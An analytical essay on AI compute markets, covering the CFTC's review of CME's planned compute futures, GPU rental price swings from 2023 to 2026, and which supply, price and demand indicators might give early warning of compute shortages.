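CME planned to launch its compute futures on 5 October. On 21 September the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raised novel or complex issues (金融界, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*, 2026). The CFTC was already collecting public comments on the whole compute derivatives market. It sees possible benefits for risk management and price discovery but is concerned about opaque pricing and market concentration (Sidley, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts*,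 2026). By 29 October it had received more than 100 responses, and exchanges were still preparing to launch their contracts (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has questioned why his company faces a long review when Kalshi already offers a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026).

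Several other companies want to enter the market. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, reports that the exchange operator ICE and a company called Architect are developing contracts based on other price benchmarks. Nodal Exchange announced its own plan in September. Published B200 indexes can differ by a third, so futures on the same chip could trade at quite different prices. A change in one contract's price over time would therefore be more useful than its level.

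Futures might reveal a discovery before it is announced, because a lab that had halved its compute needs could sell futures first, which would push the price down. But a large company could also try to influence the index that determines the payout, which is one of the CFTC's concerns. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) points to two further problems. New chips arrive every 18–24 months, so the chip behind a one-year contract may be obsolete when the contract ends. Nvidia also has more than 80% of the market, so a futures price may largely be a forecast of Nvidia's pricing.

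### The end of the 2023 shortage

During the 2023 shortage, the purchase price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000, and speculators hoarded the chips, according to *AI Token Futures Market*. Neither the price nor the hoarding signaled that the shortage would soon ease. By the last quarter of 2024, the one-year rental price had dropped from about $2.98 to $2.00 an hour.

Supply plans were a better guide. In mid-2023 TSMC was expanding its packaging capacity as fast as it could, and told investors it expected the packaging shortage to ease towards the end of 2024. Someone who relied on that statement would have predicted the fall in rents about a year ahead.

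They would have been right partly by luck. Epoch AI's component estimates show that AI chips were still using nearly all the suitable packaging capacity in early 2025. Rents fell anyway, because a factory running at full capacity still adds to the stock of chips every month. A fully booked supplier is evidence that more chips would sell, but not that rents are about to rise.

### DeepSeek and the stock market

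On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value. Investors were reacting to R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model from DeepSeek. If a Chinese company could build such a model with relatively few chips, the world might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed when they priced Nvidia's shares.

Some of the evidence had been public for much longer. In May 2024, eight months before the crash, DeepSeek priced its V2 model so low that it set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. The low token prices were a possible warning of a more efficient method, though an outsider could also have attributed them to subsidies. At the end of December, the technical report on DeepSeek's V3 model put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. GPU rents were not a useful signal, because they had been falling throughout 2024 as more chips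 came into service and would probably have looked much the same without DeepSeek.

The fall in Nvidia's shares poorly predicted what followed. One-year rents for H100s had dropped by a third in a little over a year before the shares fell. They then fell by only 15% between the last quarter of 2024 and October 2025, although Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Demand must have grown greatly to absorb the added compute.

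Cheap models may have contributed to the next shortage. SemiAnalysis describes the rapid adoption of openly available models in late 2025, along with growing AI use overall, as the first sign of the coming surge in demand for compute. DeepSeek's methods reduced the compute needed for a given task, but if the fall in the shares is a fair measure of investors' beliefs, investors underestimated how many more tasks people would then run.

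### The rise from late 2025

The one-year H100 price started rising after October and had passed $2 by late January, which few people had expected. In an interview with theCUBE, Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, recalls people asking in 2025 why anyone needed a price index when compute would always get cheaper. SemiAnalysis reports that financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming that a GPU would remain useful for six years.

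Memory prices gave the earliest warning. They had been rising fast for several quarters before accelerating in January 2026. They also helped cause the shortage by delaying new servers. But memory prices have gone through many booms and busts unrelated to AI, so treating every boom as a warning about GPUs would have produced many false alarms.

GPU availability gave a much shorter warning. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February, but the on-demand price range in January was the same as in October. A company that tracked how many GPUs it could rent would have noticed the shortage a month or two before one that tracked only posted prices.

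Share prices were again misleading. When SemiAnalysis reported the surge in rents that spring, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and other companies that rent out GPUs were near their lowest level in 6–12 months, even though higher rents should have increased these companies' profits. Investors may have doubted that the shortage would last or worried about something else, such as debt.

### Counting the false alarms

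More chips were on the way before the 2023 shortage ended, before the DeepSeek crash and before rents rose in 2026. Planned supply therefore pointed towards lower rents all three times, but rents fell only the first two times. Predicting a fall every year would have been just as accurate. The discount on one-year contracts relative to on-demand GPUs gave no sign of the turn either. In the last two episodes, for which figures are available, it was 33% in the last quarter of 2024, before rents fell, and 35% in October 2025, before they rose.

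In spring 2026, one series of GPU prices falsely suggested that the shortage was ending. GPU Markets' *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026), an unsigned research note, reports that listed B200 spot prices fell from $6.66 to $5.88 between mid-March and mid-April, and attributes the fall to customers moving into long contracts. According to the investor Tunguz, Ornn's B200 price more than doubled over roughly the same weeks, from $2.31 to $4.95. That rise suggested that the shortage was getting much worse, as did the contract market.

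Tunguz suggests watching for major AI model releases, because every one since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 rental prices. This is a weak test because major releases are frequent. If three labs each release a major model every two months, there is a release about every 20 days, so almost any jump in prices will closely follow one.

The fall in rents in November 2026 could be another false alarm. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that three index providers found rents broadly stable in early December, after a single dip in on-demand prices caused by the new American export rule. Ornn's B200 price was $8.92, 40% higher than three months earlier. But it was slightly below its late-November level and about 10% below its peak, so the decline may not be over.

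### What is visible years ahead

The best argument that these signals could give early warning is that chips need factories, buildings and power, which all take years to build. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that companies will add more than 50 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, about as much as the world had at the end of 2024. It bases this on the number of buildings under construction and on nearly $1 trillion of binding leases signed in 2026. Forty sites in advanced construction account for more than 24 gigawatts.

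The investor Brad Gerstner says he expects only about 25 gigawatts. Those 40 sites alone would provide nearly all of that, so his estimate looks too low unless many are badly delayed. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors work at SemiAnalysis, which sells the data behind the forecast, but anyone with satellite images can check whether the buildings exist.

It is much harder to predict which part of the supply chain will be scarce. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and logic chips could replace data centres and power as the main constraint in 2027–28. 中财网 reports the opposite worry, that there could be more chips than data centres can hold. A rough calculation shows why both views are plausible. JPMorgan expects 23.3 million AI chips to ship in 2027. If each one needs 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server, they will need about 42 gigawatts. The forecast is 50 gigawatts,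 so an error of a fifth in either number could change which of the two is scarce. Many of the chips will use less than 1.8 kilowatts, and some of the buildings will serve other purposes.

High rents also help predict supply. At current prices, a B200 earns back its cost in about nine months, according to 中财网, so cloud companies have a strong incentive to order more. How soon those GPUs are running depends on delivery times for memory and electrical equipment.

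Plans for new factories and data centres can show how much compute will exist in 2027, but not whether it will be enough, because no comparable plans show future demand. In 2025, chip supply grew about as fast as forecasters could have expected, but demand grew even faster, so rental prices rose a few months later.

### What prices cannot anticipate

A price can reflect only what buyers and sellers know. If three researchers discover a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, their lab has good reason to keep it secret. The lab might cancel some chip orders, but outsiders could attribute that to weak sales or a delayed building. It is more likely to keep the chips and train a better model. Chip rents would then stay the same even though the lab's scarce input had changed from compute to something else.

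Even public information can take time to affect prices. Investors could have read DeepSeek's V3 report a month before Nvidia's shares fell. They were reacting to public news, so a careful reader of the report would have learned nothing new about DeepSeek's methods from the fall.

A forecast based on prices can also prevent what it predicts. If forward rates show a shortage in 2028, companies will build more data centres, and the shortage may never occur. The forecast would then look like a false alarm, even though it had been useful. None of the three historical cases can test this, because no public forward curve existed at the time.

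### Which indicators are worth watching

The record supports a short list, in which quantities matter at least as much as prices.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Likely warning | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres under construction and memory makers' planned output | Future supply of compute | One to two years | Demand may grow faster or more slowly |
| Availability and one-year price of older GPUs | A shortage starting or easing | Weeks to a few months | Hoarding and new export rules |
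| Long-term rates above the on-demand price | A shortage that will last | Months | Only one clear case so far |
| Experts' hourly rates for comparable work | A shortage of usable data | Unknown | Nobody publishes a regular series |
| Internal inference, research headcount and tests on research tasks | AI taking over research | Months, if labs publish promptly | Labs choose what to disclose |

Several of these signals work better in combination. Salas suggests that if companies keep increasing their investment while forward rates fall, supply may be catching up. If token prices and forward rates fall together, demand may be weakening. Neither condition held in November 2026, when 12- and 24-month rates for the B200 were still well above their May levels.

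Customers' spending may also give a warning. Parekh notes that B200 rents rose by 48% after late August while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49%. A company that rented B200s and sold tokens at Anthropic's prices would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens per GPU-hour to earn the same revenue for each dollar of rent. Few companies could improve their software that much in three months, so either token prices had to recover or rents had to stop rising. Phillips quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who says that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending the fastest. If other customers do the same, demand for GPUs will grow more slowly in 2027.

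The most useful data on automation is inside the labs. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside researchers begin with public estimates of headcount and compute use. They also propose that governments collect more sensitive figures confidentially and possibly publish them as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a change at the first lab to automate its research.

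Even with all these figures, an observer would probably miss a new training method until a lab released a model or cut its prices. A data shortage could also stay hidden for a long time if labs filled the gap with synthetic examples, because the cost would appear in their accounts as compute. A surge in demand, like the one from coding agents, might give only a month or two of warning, enough time to sign a one-year contract before the price rises but not to build a data centre.
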